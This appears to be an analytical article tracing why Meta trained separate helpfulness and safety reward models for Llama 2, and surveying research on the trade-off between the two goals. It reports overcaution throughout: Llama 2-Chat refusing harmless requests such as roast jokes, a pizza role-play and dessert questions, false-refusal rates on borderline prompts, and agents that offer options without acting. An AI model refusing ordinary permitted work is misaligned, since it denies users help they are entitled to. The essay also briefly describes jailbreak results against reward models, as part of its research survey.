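Adding the safety data raised the number of false refusals on ordinary helpfulness prompts from one (0.006%) to eight (about 0.05%), too few to have much effect on the average helpfulness score. The researchers also wrote 210 borderline prompts that sounded dangerous but were not, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a kind of sweet. The model wrongly refused 15% of these (about 32) without the added safety data and 27% (about 57) with it.

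Three of Meta's examples show how the reward formula might treat such refusals. Each pair of rows compares an answer from the model trained with 1% of the safety data to one from the model trained with all of it. The last two columns show Meta's formula applied to the scores, before rescaling.

| Prompt | Safety data used | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Selected score with a tag | Selected score without a tag |
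|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes for a comedy roast | 1% | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Jokes for a comedy roast | 100% | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| Going for pizza, in the role of someone with strong opinions about it | 1% | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Going for pizza, in the role of someone with strong opinions about it | 100% | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| The taste of a dessert called "sex in a pan" | 1% | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
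| The taste of a dessert called "sex in a pan" | 100% | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.07 |

When trained on all the safety data, the model refused to write the roast jokes, refused the pizza request with a lecture on respectful language, and misread the dessert question as being about sex. The cautious answer would score higher on all three prompts if they were tagged as safety prompts, but only on the roast if they weren't, because the other answer to the roast prompt had a safety score below the cut-off.

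The helpfulness reward model could therefore give a pointless refusal a low score, such as 0.04 for the pizza lecture, but that score affected training only if the formula selected it. Mistakenly tagging a harmless prompt as unsafe would reward the policy for refusing it.

Users soon noticed Llama 2's caution. Interconnects described refusals to explain how to make spicy mayonnaise or how to "kill" a process (stop a computer program). Its author called the pair of reward models an "awesome technological innovation" but thought Meta's way of combining them needed work, because it was unclear what to do when an answer scored high on one and low on the other. Touvron and colleagues had acknowledged that their safety tuning sometimes "goes too far".

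The reward formula was only one possible cause of false refusals. Interconnects pointed out that reward models with an accuracy of 65% to 75% are imperfect, so a policy trained against them for too long will overdo whatever they reward. It also raised the possibility that the instructions users placed before their prompts were partly responsible. Meta's researchers found that context distillation could also cause false refusals, so they used it only on adversarial prompts.

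## Where did Meta's separation of helpfulness and safety come from?

Unlike DeepMind's researchers with Sparrow, Touvron and colleagues at Meta link their two reward models to a finding by Anthropic. They write that helpfulness and safety "sometimes trade off", citing Anthropic's April 2022 paper, and that this can make it hard for a single reward model to do well on both. They say they trained two models "to address this", and repeat in an appendix that the tension led them to separate the models.

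If the passage is taken at face value, Anthropic influenced Meta, which chose its design because of a problem Anthropic had reported. Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, read it that way. In *Llama 2: an incredible open LLM* (2023), he wrote that Meta used two reward models to avoid the trade-off "identified in Anthropic's work". Lambert had early access to the paper, but he was summarising its text and had no separate account of how Meta made the decision, so his reading adds little to the passage itself.

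### Does Anthropic's finding support two reward models?

Anthropic's paper supports Meta's claim that helpfulness and safety can conflict, but gives less support to its claim that a single reward model struggles to learn both. Bai and colleagues' largest reward models, with 52 billion parameters, learned both goals well from mixed data. Meta built reward models from chat models with up to 70 billion parameters, so Anthropic's results gave it little reason to expect a single model of that size to fail.

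Touvron and colleagues fill this gap with their own argument, for which they cite no one. They write that a single reward model would have to pick the better answer and also distinguish adversarial prompts from safe ones, and that the tension between helpfulness and safety might confuse it during training. Bai and colleagues had guessed that their single model was sorting prompts in this way. Anthropic let one model learn the extra task, while Meta wanted to simplify what each model had to learn. Meta still had to tag risky prompts, though, before its formula could choose between the two scores.

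Anthropic had suggested two different remedies, neither of which involves a second reward model. One was to have raters choose the best reply to a harmful request. Meta's annotators did choose the safer answer, which may be a sign of influence, but picking the better answer is the normal way to collect comparisons, and Touvron and colleagues credit no one for it. The other remedy, which Lambert drew from Anthropic's work in his follow-up post for Interconnects, was to develop a helpful model first and a harmless one afterwards, because doing both at once produces evasive behaviour.

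### Anthropic's data

Meta lists 122,387 helpfulness comparisons and 43,966 harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic among the data for its reward models. Together they are only about 6% of the 2.9 million comparisons listed, but they mattered more at the beginning, when Touvron and colleagues relied on public data. Meta's own collection did not become larger than Anthropic's until the sixth weekly batch.

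Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons were especially hard to replace. Meta's other public datasets covered summaries, answers to questions, forum posts and synthetic instructions, and none of them focused on attempts to provoke harmful answers. Touvron and colleagues don't say whether Meta's first reward models were already separate, but if they were, the safety model must have depended heavily on Anthropic's data.

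Lambert said Meta's researchers did little to explain why their final safety reward model still needed Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. By then Meta had more than a million comparisons of its own and could probably have managed without Anthropic's.

Meta may also have got the idea of separate reward models from the HH data, whose helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons come in separate parts. But Anthropic had the same two collections and combined them.

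*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the HH dataset, describes it as the first open dataset to set out the helpful and harmless objectives that developers later built into Llama 2 and Google's Gemini. This claim about goals fits the evidence from Meta's data, but it does not explain why Meta trained a separate model for each goal.

### Words and methods from Anthropic

Meta's researchers usually write "safety" where Anthropic wrote "harmlessness", but Touvron and colleagues use the older word when comparing successive versions of Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT. The instructions they placed before prompts during human evaluation describe "a helpful, respectful and honest assistant" and forbid harmful content. They also asked raters which of two answers was better, meaning "helpful while also being safe and honest". The evaluation therefore included honesty, although Meta had no reward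 model for it.

These phrases resemble Anthropic's, but such language was common by 2023. MPT, another company's chat model, was also instructed to give helpful and honest answers. Meta could have picked up the wording from Anthropic's papers or from any developer that already used it.

The borrowed methods are easier to trace. Touvron and colleagues credit Anthropic's 2021 assistant paper for context distillation, which they say inspired their technique for making a model follow an instruction throughout a long conversation. For rejection sampling, they cite Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* and a 2019 paper that proposed the same way of reranking answers, then explain what they added. Their reference list includes at least five Anthropic papers.

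Meta's researchers credit Anthropic with identifying the problem that led them to train two reward models, but they name no source for the idea of using two. Since they acknowledge other methods they borrowed, they probably considered this one their own or too obvious to need a source.

Touvron and colleagues also cite Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* for its examples of successful attacks on language models. That paper's phrase "harmlessness preference model" could have misled a reader into thinking that Anthropic already used separate models, but nothing in Touvron and colleagues' discussion of reward models suggests that it misled them.

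### Meta's other reasons for separating the goals

Meta also had practical reasons that did not depend on Anthropic's measurements, such as wanting to give annotators specific guidelines for each kind of comparison. Touvron and colleagues cite no one for this reason, though it resembles DeepMind's argument for showing each rater one short rule.

Specific guidelines justify collecting two datasets, but they don't require two reward models, since Anthropic trained a single model on both kinds of data. Still, once Meta had separate data, separate models were convenient because the researchers could try different data mixtures for each and teach the safety model to recognise unsafe answers without changing the helpfulness model.

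Meta's plan to release the model's weights gave it another reason to concentrate on safety. Thomas Scialom, one of the project's science and engineering leaders and the paper's last author, said in Super Data Science Podcast's *SDS 713* (2023) that companies offering a model through their own servers can restrict access and add classifiers. Anyone can modify a model after downloading its weights, so he thought Meta had to set an even higher bar for safety than those companies.

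A safety reward model judges during training whether an answer is acceptable, roughly as a safety classifier does after training. Developers already knew how to build such classifiers, and Google's LaMDA had used a safety score to filter its replies. Meta could have used one as a reward without learning anything from Anthropic about conflicting goals.

Scialom also said that for a first open release on this scale, he preferred to make the model too safe and relax it later if necessary. This preference is easier to act on with two scores, because Meta could base the reward for risky prompts on the safety score. A single score would have mixed safety with everything else that annotators liked.

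Meta may also have added the safety reward model to work already under way. Touvron and colleagues describe integrating safety into "the general RLHF pipeline", a step that included training "a safety-specific reward model". In *llama 3*, a July 2024 interview on the Latent Space podcast, Scialom said the Llama 2 team had to limit its scope and focused mainly on helpfulness and following instructions. If the team had started with a helpfulness model, adding a second would have been less disruptive than retraining the first on both goals. But the paper doesn't give the order in which Meta trained its first reward models, so this explanation is a guess.

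### Why are Sparrow and LaMDA missing?

Sparrow and LaMDA are the closest published precedents for Meta's design. When the Llama 2 paper came out, Sparrow had been public for ten months and LaMDA for eighteen, but the paper cites neither. Meta's formula, like LaMDA's, checks safety against a threshold before considering the quality of an answer. This similarity is weak evidence of copying, because a threshold is an obvious choice for anyone who wants safety to come first.

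Meta's researchers knew other safety research from DeepMind. They cite *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, which supplied many of Sparrow's rules, and *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, whose second author, Amelia Glaese, later led the Sparrow paper. They also cite Google's PaLM models and compare Llama 2-Chat with one of them, so they were willing to cite a competitor. It would be surprising if nobody on a team this large had heard of Sparrow.

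But Touvron and colleagues discuss earlier work on RLHF in only two short paragraphs, which mention a handful of papers. They also list Anthropic's 2021 assistant paper twice in their references, and they credit context distillation to that paper in one section and to *Constitutional AI* in another. They could easily have left out a relevant paper by accident.

The missing references are therefore weak evidence that Meta worked independently of DeepMind. Meta's team may have read about Sparrow and forgotten where the idea came from, or never thought of the two systems as similar. The omission still weakens the case that Meta took the idea directly from Sparrow, because no acknowledgement, reused data or distinctive shared feature supports it.

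### Meta's earlier research on chatbots

Meta had already worked on chatbot safety before Llama 2. Its researchers wrote *Recipes for safety in open-domain chatbots* (2021) and contributed to *Anticipating safety issues in E2E conversational AI*, from the same year. In 2022 the company released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot the public could try. If Llama 2's design had grown out of this work, one would expect the projects to share researchers or the Llama 2 paper to acknowledge the earlier work.

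Touvron and colleagues do cite the two 2021 papers, but for other points. They cite *Recipes for safety* when explaining why they left toxic text in the data used to train the original Llama 2 model. They thought a model that had seen such text would need fewer examples during safety training. They cite the other paper for general problems with chatbots, such as privacy and misleading claims of expertise. They do not cite BlenderBot 3.

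The author lists also suggest that the Llama 2 team came mostly from elsewhere in the company. Many had worked on Galactica, a language model for science, or on the first Llama model. A smaller group had studied bias in language models, including how dialogue models respond to people's names. The table compares the author lists of these works with that of the Llama 2 paper.

| Earlier work | Number of authors | Also authors of Llama 2 |
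|---|---|---|
| Galactica (2022) | 9 | 8 |
| Llama 1 (2023) | 14 | 6 |
| Study of bias in language models (2022) | 5 | 3 |
| Study of names and bias in dialogue models (2021) | 2 | 2 |
| *Recipes for safety in open-domain chatbots* (2021) | 6 | 0 |
| *Anticipating safety issues in E2E conversational AI* (2021) | 7 | 0 |

The overlap with Galactica includes its lead author, Ross Taylor. Interconnects' *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* covers his later work on training Llama. Lambert noticed the same pattern from outside Meta, and thought the organisation behind Llama 2 looked distinct from the company's original AI research laboratory.

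Llama 2 still had some links to the chatbot researchers. Angela Fan, one of its technical and management leaders, had written a 2020 overview of conversational agents with Jason Weston, Emily Dinan and others. Weston and Dinan also co-wrote *Recipes for safety*, and Weston reviewed an early version of the Llama 2 paper. Eric Michael Smith and Adina Williams, who wrote the study of names and bias, also worked on Llama 2.

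So the team had colleagues who could have advised it to score safety separately. But reviewers normally read a paper after the main design decisions have been made, and the studies of bias concerned a narrower problem than how to reward a chat model. The evidence for an internal source is weaker for Meta than for DeepMind, where many of the same people built both Sparrow and its predecessors.

### How Meta's team learned RLHF

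Meta also had much less experience with RLHF than DeepMind had when it built Sparrow. Scialom told Latent Space that Meta's first project to collect human ratings for RLHF was Galactica Instruct, a planned instruction-following version of Galactica. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Meta's leaders wanted a similar product as soon as possible. Scialom recalled a month or two of deciding what to do, after which the company strongly supported Llama 2.

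The published papers gave his team "some intuition", he said, but the team still did not know how many comparisons to collect, which algorithm to use or how often to retrain the models. It "had to reinvent the wheel" in very little time. It also had to set up everything else, from annotation contracts to the procedures for collecting ratings.

This account is compatible with both influence and independent work. A team new to RLHF had good reason to study Anthropic's paper closely, especially since Anthropic had released data with it. But one that had to settle so many practical questions alone could well have chosen two reward models the same way, as a convenient solution to an immediate problem.

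Scialom was more specific about outside help when he discussed safety on the Super Data Science Podcast in 2023. He said Meta had taken "a lot of inspiration" from work at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the team had applied all the methods it could, along with some new ones that it described in the paper. This is good evidence that Anthropic influenced Meta's safety work in general, but he didn't say whether the separate reward models were borrowed or new.

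The dates easily allow for influence from Anthropic's paper, which came out in April 2022. Meta gathered its comparisons in 14 weekly batches before releasing Llama 2 in July 2023, so it must have started by about mid-April 2023. It could have started earlier, but Scialom's account suggests that the project took shape only after ChatGPT appeared. Meta therefore almost certainly chose its reward models after Anthropic had published, whereas DeepMind may have settled on Sparrow's design beforehand.

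### Did Meta add the citation afterwards?

Meta's researchers may have separated the models for convenience and cited Anthropic only when they had to explain the choice. A survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues found that scientists often discover references late in a project. The explanation in the Llama 2 paper is also very short, and the paper gives other reasons that would have been enough to justify collecting the data separately.

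But Meta's team probably knew about Anthropic's paper before writing its own. Among the public comparisons available for Meta's first reward models, only Anthropic's focused on harm. It is hard to believe that an entire team used this data without learning about the paper that introduced it, so the researchers probably knew about the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness from early in the project.

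Meta's evidence that helpfulness and safety conflict also supports the order of events in its paper. Touvron and colleagues needed two reward models to get the conflicting scores in their appendix, so those scores could not have persuaded them to separate the models. They do not report that a single model trained on both goals worked badly. Unless they left such a test out of the paper, they were relying on an earlier finding or on their own expectations. They write that "previous studies" had observed the tension, but they cite only one, by Anthropic.

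Even so, the team could have known about Anthropic's finding and believed it, but been planning to use two reward models anyway. Scialom described a similar case. In February 2023 he and his colleagues published Toolformer, a language model that could use tools such as calculators. About a month later, OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT use outside services. OpenAI cited Toolformer, and some people accused it of copying the idea. Scialom told Super Data Science Podcast that he thought the idea "was in the air" and that OpenAI's method was quite different. In his view, then, a company could cite a recent paper and still have reached the idea by itself.

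The evidence that Anthropic influenced Llama 2 is stronger than a citation alone, because Meta also used Anthropic's data and gave Anthropic's finding as a reason for the design. The evidence is most convincing for Anthropic's influence on the problem Meta was trying to solve and the data it used at the start. Without Anthropic's paper, Meta would still have wanted separate guidelines for annotators and a way to give safety priority, so it might have trained two reward models anyway. But it would have had to find another source of data for the safety model or wait for its own annotators to produce enough safety comparisons.

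## Does training one reward model on both goals create a conflict?

Touvron and colleagues built two reward models partly because they expected it would be hard for a single model to perform well on both helpfulness and safety. If every team that trains on both goals has this problem, DeepMind and Meta could have discovered it without reading Anthropic's paper. Independent discovery is less likely if the problem comes mostly from Anthropic's data or affects only small models.

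### How conflicting labels produce a compromise

Suppose a dataset contains many prompts that look alike to the reward model. For each prompt, a rater compares an answer that complies with one that refuses. Raters choose complying in 70% of the comparisons and refusing in 30%. If d is the score for complying minus the score for refusing, the average pairwise loss is

loss = −0.7 · log σ(d) − 0.3 · log σ(−d).

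The loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.7, which gives d = log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. The reward model then scores complying 0.85 higher than refusing on all of these prompts, including the ones where the rater wanted a refusal. More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.85 more precise.

If 75% of the prompts are harmless, 25% are dangerous, and raters choose correctly 90% of the time on both kinds, they still choose complying in 70% of all comparisons (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). But a reward model that can distinguish the two kinds of prompts can learn a different gap between the rewards for complying and refusing on each kind.

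| Reward model | Gap on harmless prompts | Gap on dangerous prompts | Agreement with raters | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't tell the prompts apart | +0.85 | +0.85 | 70% | 0.61 |
| Can tell them apart | +2.20 | −2.20 | 90% | 0.33 |

The pairwise loss therefore leads to a compromise only when the network can't identify the kind of prompt, either because it is too small or because its training data contain too few clues. This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that their largest reward models learned both goals well.

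Two reward models would not solve the problem if the prompts were indistinguishable. The helpfulness model would learn a gap of +2.20 on every prompt and the safety model a gap of −2.20, so adding the two scores would leave no preference. Something else would have to identify the dangerous prompts, as Meta's tags did. Separate scores would at least show that the goals conflict, whereas a gap of 0.85 in a single model could also come from a mild preference that both goals share.

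A harder conflict arises when raters judge the same two answers by both standards. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed reply is more helpful, but a refusal is safer. A reward model can't resolve this by recognising the prompt, because the two labels contradict each other for the same input and a single score can favour only one answer. This is a reason to use two scores, but not necessarily two networks, because one network could output both.

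### What the reward model can't see

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied this problem in *Distributional Preference Learning* as one of "hidden context", which is information that affected a rater's choice but that the reward model never receives. In the HH data, the hidden context is whether the rater was judging helpfulness or harmlessness.

They proved that training with the pairwise loss ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the probability that raters would prefer it to another answer, averaged across all alternatives and hidden contexts. Because the count depends on how often an answer wins, it tends to give too little weight to very strong preferences. For example, a chatbot that advises students on college might learn to leave out grants for poor families, because most of its users are well off and would rather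 read about something else. A rare but serious harm could be given too little weight in the same way.

The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can learn any scoring function, so a larger network would not help if the text gave no clue to the rater's goal. In the HH data, the text usually gives clues because the requests in the two parts are so different, and the conflict should be worst where those clues suggest the wrong goal.

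Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, are such a case. The researchers trained reward models on the helpful part of the HH data, the harmless part, and both together. They measured how often each model scored a harmful answer to a jailbreak above a safe one, and how often it agreed with raters on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness | r² |
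|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% | 0.89 |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% | 0.77 |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% | 0.53 |

The last column comes from a reward model that outputs a mean and a spread for each answer instead of a single score. r² is the share of the variation in scores that the answers explain, with the rest attributed to hidden context. r² fell sharply when the researchers mixed the two kinds of data, although they never gave the model labels showing which goal each rater had used.

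The mixed model was 4.4 percentage points less accurate on helpfulness than the helpfulness model, and it was far more vulnerable to jailbreaks than the harmlessness model. A single network could make up some of this loss. In one version, ranking answers by a pessimistic estimate of their score instead of the average cut the jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4% and left helpfulness accuracy at 66.2%. Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out that developers could also train two models and combine them, but only if they had recorded which goal each rater was judging. Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta all had such records.

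### Inside small reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova looked for the conflict inside the networks. They trained helpfulness, harmlessness and mixed versions of six open networks (three sizes each of SmolLM2 and the older GPT-2), using three random seeds for each version, which made 54 reward models in all. The table shows the models' accuracy on held-out comparisons of the kind they were trained on.

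| Starting network | Average of the two single-goal models | Mixed model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 70.5% | 64.4% | 6.1 |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 72.5% | 68.5% | 4.0 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 74.1% | 73.2% | 1.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 69.7% | 64.9% | 4.8 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.7% | 68.2% | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 70.6% | 64.7% | 5.9 |

In the SmolLM2 family, the disadvantage of mixing shrinks as the models get larger and almost disappears at 1.7 billion parameters, a size far smaller than Sparrow or the largest Llama 2-Chat. GPT-2 doesn't show the same trend, although the results for its largest mixed model varied a great deal between runs.

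Like Anthropic's, the single-goal models did very poorly on the goal they weren't trained for. XSTest is a set of prompts that sound dangerous, some of which are. The harmlessness models ranked the right response first on 98.7% of the prompts that called for a refusal but on only 5.8% of those that called for an answer. The helpfulness models did so on 11.5% and 91.4%, and the mixed models on 86.1% and 63.9%. The mixed models were therefore much better than either single-goal type at distinguishing when to refuse. A developer with two single-goal models would still need a way to decide which one to trust on each prompt.

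Tanwar and Atanasova also took the comparisons that at least one single-goal model got right and calculated what share the mixed model also got right. The average was 62% on safety tests and 57% on helpfulness tests. The measure is severe, which helps explain the low figures. If the two single-goal models always choose opposite answers, one of them must be right every time, so the measure equals the mixed model's accuracy.

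Even when the mixed models chose correctly, their scores were closer to zero than those of the single-goal models. The worked example predicts this, with a gap of 0.85 instead of 2.20.

To find where the conflict arose, the researchers picked out the neurons (individual units in a network) that were most active on each kind of data. About half of the neurons linked to helpfulness or harmlessness were linked to both, compared with the 30% they would have expected by chance. They then switched off groups of neurons in the mixed models:

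| Neurons switched off | Change on safety tests (points) | Change on helpfulness tests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both goals | −10.0 | −4.4 |
| Linked only to harmlessness | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Linked only to helpfulness | 0.0 | −0.8 |

The shared group was probably about twice as large as either of the other two, but this can't explain such a big difference in effect. In the single-goal models, switching off the most active neurons often improved performance on the other goal. Without those neurons, the helpfulness models lost about 7 points on helpfulness tests and gained about 5 on safety tests.

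Finally, the researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons from each single-goal model into the mixed model. They scored each test +1 if the two copies changed the results in the same direction and −1 if in opposite directions. On safety tests, the average score was −0.50 for the shared neurons and +0.38 for randomly chosen neurons. On helpfulness tests, the averages were −0.04 and +0.09, a difference too small to mean much.

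Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the two goals compete for the same neurons. The safety results support this, but the overlap may be less harmful than that suggests. A neuron that detects whether an answer complies with the request would be useful for both goals, with opposite effects on the score. Sharing it would cause problems only if the rest of the network couldn't apply the right effect for each prompt.

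### Other reasons to separate the judgements

A team might separate helpfulness from safety even if a single reward model could learn both perfectly, because people find a combined question harder to answer. When Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers for one overall preference, the workers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time. When the workers judged the goals separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. The researchers also checked a tenth of the judgements themselves and approved at least 90% of the separate ones but less than 80% of the combined ones. This is good evidence for asking two questions, but Anthropic had already done that and still trained one reward model on the answers.

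Another reason is that the prompts differ. Bai and colleagues' two datasets cover different subjects as well as having different goals for the raters, so it is hard to tell what a model trained on only one of them has failed to learn. *Safe RLHF* avoids this problem by using the same pairs of answers for both judgements, a practice it took from an earlier dataset, *BeaverTails* (2023). In *BeaverTails*, an answer's helpfulness score did not correlate significantly with whether the answer was safe. Helpfulness and safety can evidently vary almost independently across a dataset, even if they conflict sharply on particular prompts.

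Developers may also want to change the balance between helpfulness and safety later without collecting new ratings, as Sparrow's rule labels allowed. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) goes further by leaving the language model unchanged and setting the trade-off only as the model writes its answer. None of this depends on the two goals interfering with each other during training.

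### Comparing one preference with two

Dai and colleagues at Peking University published *Safe RLHF* in October 2023, three months after Llama 2. They cited both Sparrow and Llama 2, so they did not come up with separate reward models independently. But they came closer than DeepMind or Meta to testing whether separating them was worthwhile.

Their raters first labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and then ranked the answers for helpfulness and for harmlessness. A reward model learned the helpfulness rankings. A second network, the cost model, learned which answers were more harmful, and an extra loss pushed its scores above zero for unsafe answers and below zero for safe ones. The researchers then trained the policy to

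maximise average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0,

where a larger d demands safer behaviour. In practice the policy maximised reward − λ · cost, and the training algorithm kept adjusting λ. It raised λ when the average cost was over the limit and lowered it when the policy was safe enough. With λ at 2, for example, an answer needs two extra points of reward to make up for one extra point of cost. The limit applies only to the average, so individual answers can still be unsafe.

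After three rounds, the share of answers that people flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also rated the model much more helpful. The starting model, Alpaca-7B, was weak, so it had plenty of room to improve on both goals.

For comparison, the researchers collected a single overall preference for each pair of first-round answers and trained a policy on these with ordinary RLHF. The policy became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than under *Safe RLHF*. The comparison changed the labels, the number of models and the training algorithm all at once, so it can't show which change caused the difference.

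*Safe RLHF* also tested a version that kept both models but replaced the adjustable λ with a fixed weight, using seven values from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights sacrificed one goal to the other, and GPT-4 judged even the moderate weights worse than the adjustable version. So at least part of the advantage came from how the method balanced the two scores, not from having separate scores.

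Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, using a larger dataset from the same university. They collected both kinds of preference for the same pairs of answers and trained three chat models based on successive generations of Llama. The table shows how often each trained model beat the version it started from.

| Starting model | Helpfulness, one overall preference | Helpfulness, separate preferences | Harmlessness, one overall preference | Harmlessness, separate preferences |
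|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate preferences did better in every case, usually by three to six points, but a single preference still produced large gains on both goals. Ji and colleagues also used ordinary RLHF for the single preference and the adjustable method for the separate ones, so, as before, it is unclear whether the separation or the method caused the difference.

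### Was Anthropic's data to blame?

Much of the evidence for a conflict comes from the HH data, and *Beyond the Safety Bundle* found serious faults in them. Its authors read 4,200 conversations ending in the answer that counted as the more harmless of the two. They sorted these into three groups:

- 11.8% were acceptable, because the assistant declined for safety reasons or explained the harm;
- 44.5% were harmless only because the assistant had failed, for example by writing nonsense, repeating the question or misunderstanding it;
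- 43.7% were harmful, and had won only because the alternative was worse.

Each conversation had only one reader, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the pattern is hard to dismiss. A reward model trained on these comparisons will often learn to prefer an incompetent answer to a competent one, which will make it worse at judging helpfulness for reasons that have little to do with safety.

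The audit also found that the two parts of the dataset shared almost no topics. Typical topics were cooking, history and holidays in the helpfulness part, and digital piracy and alcohol in the harmlessness part. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness part, so a model could learn to treat them as signs of danger.

The researchers trained three older language models on the data with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The models trained only on the helpfulness part refused almost nothing. Those trained on the full dataset refused 44% to 63% of unsafe XSTest prompts, but also 16% to 34% of safe ones. The GPT-2 version refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people.

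Removing every example whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms reduced needless refusals in two of the three models, including a drop from 34% to 23% in the GPT-2 version. It also reduced refusals of unsafe prompts in all three, so some trade-off remained.

According to the audit, the trade-off between helpfulness and safety comes from a fault in the data, but people have treated it as inherent. Half of the 100 influential papers surveyed mentioned the trade-off, often as an unavoidable result of making models safe. The argument is persuasive for one side of the conflict, since Anthropic's harmlessness labels could easily explain why a model trained on them is bad at recognising a helpful answer. But they can't explain why a model trained *only* on helpfulness comparisons favours dangerous answers to dangerous requests. DeepMind saw a related problem with its own data, when Sparrow's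 preference reward led the policy to break more rules.

The tension also appears in tests built to avoid some of these faults. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, does not treat refusal as the only safe answer, and it was designed so that its safer answers would not be less helpful. Even so, strong reward models that did well on helpfulness tended to rank lower on harmlessness. Some of them may have learned this from the widely used HH data.

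### Does the trade-off disappear with better training?

Results from 2025 and 2026 show that developers can reduce the trade-off considerably. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, August 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as its safety rules allowed. The reward is the product of two scores from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Suppose full instructions for something dangerous score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a curt refusal scores 0.2 and 1, and safe general advice scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are then 0, 0.2 and 0.6, so the policy learns to give the advice.

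OpenAI tested this by comparing two models that differed only in their safety training. The newer training method improved safety on requests that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, kept it about the same on other requests, and made safe answers more helpful. Part of the improvement came from a broader definition of helpfulness, which gives credit for refusals that include a reason and offer alternatives. Anthropic had wanted answers like these in 2022 but had hardly any in its data. OpenAI's result weakens the idea that making a model safer must make it less helpful. It doesn't weaken the case for measuring safety and helpfulness separately, because OpenAI's method still scores each one.

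The choice of prompts matters too. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model with DPO on safety comparisons, helpfulness comparisons or both. They measured how often its answers were harmless and how often those answers were more helpful than the starting model's, with 50% meaning no change in helpfulness.

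| Training | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Safety only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Helpfulness only | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| One goal after the other | 99.8% | 39.6% |
| Both goals together | 99.5% | 54.4% |

Training on both goals together improved both helpfulness and safety, but the model was much less helpful than when it was trained for helpfulness alone. Huang and colleagues blamed prompts that test only one goal at a time. On purely dangerous prompts, more than 30% of the answers got the lowest score for helpfulness, and drawing 64 answers instead of 16 did not produce better ones. When they rewrote such prompts to combine a risky request with a legitimate one, the average result of training on both goals improved by a further 4.6%.

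Other methods have reduced needless refusals without eliminating them. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) tried to teach models a generally safe role instead of a habit of refusing. One 4-billion-parameter model fully refused 27.2% of harmless XSTest prompts after this training, compared with 40.0% after standard safety training. In *SafeSearch* (2025), a study of models that search the web, removing the helpfulness reward more than doubled the refusal rate.

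The trade-off has been harder to avoid in agents, which are models that take actions with software tools. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that gains in safety consistently came with proportional losses in helpfulness, regardless of the training method (R² = 0.77). Training for both at once only moved an agent to another point along this trade-off. This happened even though the training data included examples from models that did well on both. A simple strategy, gathering information and then offering the user clear options without acting, also usually scored perfectly for safety and highly for helpfulness.

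## Did other developers facing the same conflict also separate their reward models?

Several developers facing the same conflict between helpfulness and safety used a single reward model, which suggests that the conflict didn't make separate models necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic each trained an assistant on a single reward model in 2022, and Meta went back to one in 2024. OpenAI and Google began to use additional scores in 2023, but they didn't always divide them into helpfulness and safety.

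### InstructGPT: helpfulness first

OpenAI published InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, in March 2022, a month before Anthropic's report. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a single reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on labellers' rankings of four to nine answers to each prompt.

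OpenAI's researchers knew that their goals for InstructGPT could conflict, for example when a user asked for something harmful. During training they prioritized helpfulness, because any other choice would have required "difficult design decisions" that they left to future work. In the final evaluations, however, they told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, since these were what the researchers really cared about.

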